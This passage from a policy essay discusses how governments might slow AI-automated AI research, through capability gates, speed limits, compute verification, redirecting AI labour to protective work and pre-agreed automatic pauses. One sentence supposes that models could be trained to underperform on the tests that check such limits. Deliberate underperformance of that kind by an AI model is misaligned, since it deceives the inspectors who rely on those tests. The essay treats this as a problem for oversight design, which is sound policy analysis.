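A law could slow development with a gate or a speed limit. A gate blocks a model that has reached some level of capability until its developer shows that the safeguards are adequate. A speed limit caps how much capabilities may grow in a given period, however good the safeguards are. Amodei wants both, and Chan and colleagues ask governments to consider both.

A gate adds no time if the developer can pass the tests at once, and could add years if nobody can. A speed limit adds a predictable amount of time, but companies might do nothing useful with it. In the earlier example, the window covers five years of progress at the old pace, so it lasts six months at tenfold speed. A single six-week pause would extend it to seven and a half months. A limit of three times the old pace would extend it to 20 months, and a limit of twice the old pace, close to Anthropic's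 current speed, to two and a half years.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft before Congress that would let the US government require companies to limit how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside the companies. Its main measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Any limit needs a quantity that inspectors can measure, and capability is hard to measure. After 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR still thought the company's speed-up could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3, so inspectors with the same evidence couldn't say whether the company had kept to a limit of 2. A company might also train its models to do badly on the tests used to check the limit. Inspectors could more easily check when a training run started, how many chips it used and how much compute went to AI-run research. But these measures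 would miss gains from much better algorithms, which a company could find without using any more chips. The best available limit may therefore be on compute, with a margin for software improvements.

Checking compliance inside one country mainly requires access. Embedded evaluators could compare a company's records with what its staff and systems are doing. Chan and colleagues also suggest closer oversight of data centres that run automated research, and procedures that would let their operators pause particular research workloads. A selective pause would matter because the same data centre may also be running software for hospitals and banks.

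To verify an agreement between rival countries, inspectors would have to establish where the large stocks of chips are and what they are being used for, without learning military or commercial secrets. They would also need some assurance that nobody was running a hidden data centre. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop these tools before they have an agreement to enforce. Among their sources on verifying agreements to pace AI, and on how countries might deter one another from scaling up automated research, is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 work from the AI Futures Project by Larsen, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others. Larsen, Kokotajlo and Lifland also helped write the best-known fast scenario, and *AI 2040: Plan A* considers how to avoid one.

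Until such checks exist, rivals who don't slow down remain a problem. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down and still keep China behind by using export controls. Chip controls would help with that, but they also give China a reason to see any proposed limit as part of the same effort to contain it, which is how the *Global Times* reacted.

Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule for slowing AI companies down could let a government hold back every company except the one it prefers. If progress were very fast, holding the others back for a few months could decide which company controlled the most capable AI. The rule would be harder to abuse if it set the same published threshold for every company and expired unless legislators renewed it. Courts could also review its use, but if a review took three months, the systems in question would already be obsolete.

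Another risk is that legislators will write rules before anyone knows the relevant facts. The framework Anthropic proposed in June would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and have at least $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. As algorithms improve, a company will need fewer calculations to build an equally dangerous model. The Decoder reports that Anthropic therefore wants yearly reviews and an eventual switch to thresholds based on capability. If research sped up tenfold, even yearly reviews could come too late. Legislators can reduce the problem by setting a rule's purpose in law and letting an agency change the numbers, but this gives the agency more discretion and makes abuse easier.

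Slowing down also delays the benefits of AI, which matters personally to Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would otherwise speed up medicine, a year's delay could mean that many people die who would have lived. The harm depends on what slows down. A limit on using AI to build better AI wouldn't stop researchers from using existing systems to look for new drugs, and much of the delay in medicine comes from trials and manufacturing. But the limit would postpone discoveries that only a more capable system could make.

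### Turning AI labour to protective work

Cotra hopes companies will move AI labour from AI research to protective work during the window. On its own, this might slow AI progress surprisingly little.

The table shows what would happen if a company moved some of its AI researchers or compute. It uses the earlier formula for labour and compute with an elasticity of 0.8, which matches Davidson and Houlden's guess of an eightfold speed-up from 900 times as much research labour. It treats the chips that run AI researchers as separate from the chips those researchers use for experiments.

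| What the company moves to protective work | Speed of software progress, compared with the old pace |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 times |
| Half of its AI researchers | 7 times |
| Nine-tenths of its AI researchers | 5 times |
| Half of its AI researchers and half of its experiment compute | 4 times |

If compute limits research this much, a company could move half of its AI researchers to protective work and keep most of its lead. It would gain a very large protective workforce but hardly any extra time. To gain time as well, it would have to give up compute. Some protective work needs a lot of compute anyway, since studying dangerous goals in AI may require training many models. If labour turned out to matter more than compute, moving AI researchers would slow progress more.

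The plan also depends on the order in which AI's abilities arrive, as Cotra warned. The workshop's discussion of specialised data shows how AI could become very good at AI research while remaining poor at protective work. AI companies have excellent data on AI research because they do it every day, but much less on how to run a vaccine factory or protect a power grid. People could narrow this gap by collecting data on protective work now and building tests that show when AI has become useful for it.

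Leading AI companies have made no public commitment on how much AI labour they would redirect, or when. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 employees is a step in that direction, but human employees will soon be a small part of the effective research workforce. A useful commitment would cover compute as well as AI researchers, name the event that triggers it, and let outsiders check the result. The outside check may be the hardest part to get, since Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities.

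Governments could pay for some of the work instead of waiting for companies to volunteer. Chan and colleagues suggest tax incentives, prizes, compute grants and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product before anyone has developed it. A promise to buy a new vaccine or a secure version of widely used software would give companies a reason to put AI researchers on it. Such promises work less well for research on controlling AI, because a buyer would have trouble judging whether the product works as claimed.

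### What has to exist beforehand

Most of these measures would work during the window only if people had prepared for them. The table separates the preparation from the steps people could take at short notice.

| Measure | Needed before the window opens | Possible inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning indicators | Comparable figures from earlier years, and evaluators who know the company | Weekly reports instead of half-yearly ones |
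| Blocking a model | Legal authority, tests and trained staff | An order against a particular model |
| Limiting speed | A quantity that inspectors can measure, and legal permission for companies to coordinate | A tighter or looser limit |
| Pausing research at a data centre | Procedures agreed with the operator, and a way to single out the right workload | The pause itself |
| Slowing down with a rival country | Inspection methods and a working hotline | A joint slowdown after a serious incident |
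| Redirecting AI labour | A list of projects, the data for them and people who can check the results | The transfer of AI researchers and compute |
| Preventing abuse of these powers | Public rules for the government's own AI, and AI tools for courts and legislators | A challenge to a particular order |

War games can show which preparations are missing, and Chan and colleagues recommend that governments run them. A simulated emergency might reveal, for example, that nobody has the authority to pause a data centre at the weekend.

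Someone still has to decide when to act, and the CSET workshop suggests that the evidence will be ambiguous when it matters most. A government that waits for every expert to agree may not act until AI has already automated the research. It could instead agree in advance on an automatic six-week pause, which would start when several indicators crossed set levels and which officials could extend. The pause would hold back up to 14 months' worth of progress at the old pace if research really were moving ten times as fast, but at most about three months' worth if the alarm were false and research were only twice as fast. Companies would have some reason to keep their figures just below the trigger, so evaluators would need to collect the figures themselves. Unless rivals had to follow the same rule, the pause would be safe only for a leader more than six weeks ahead.
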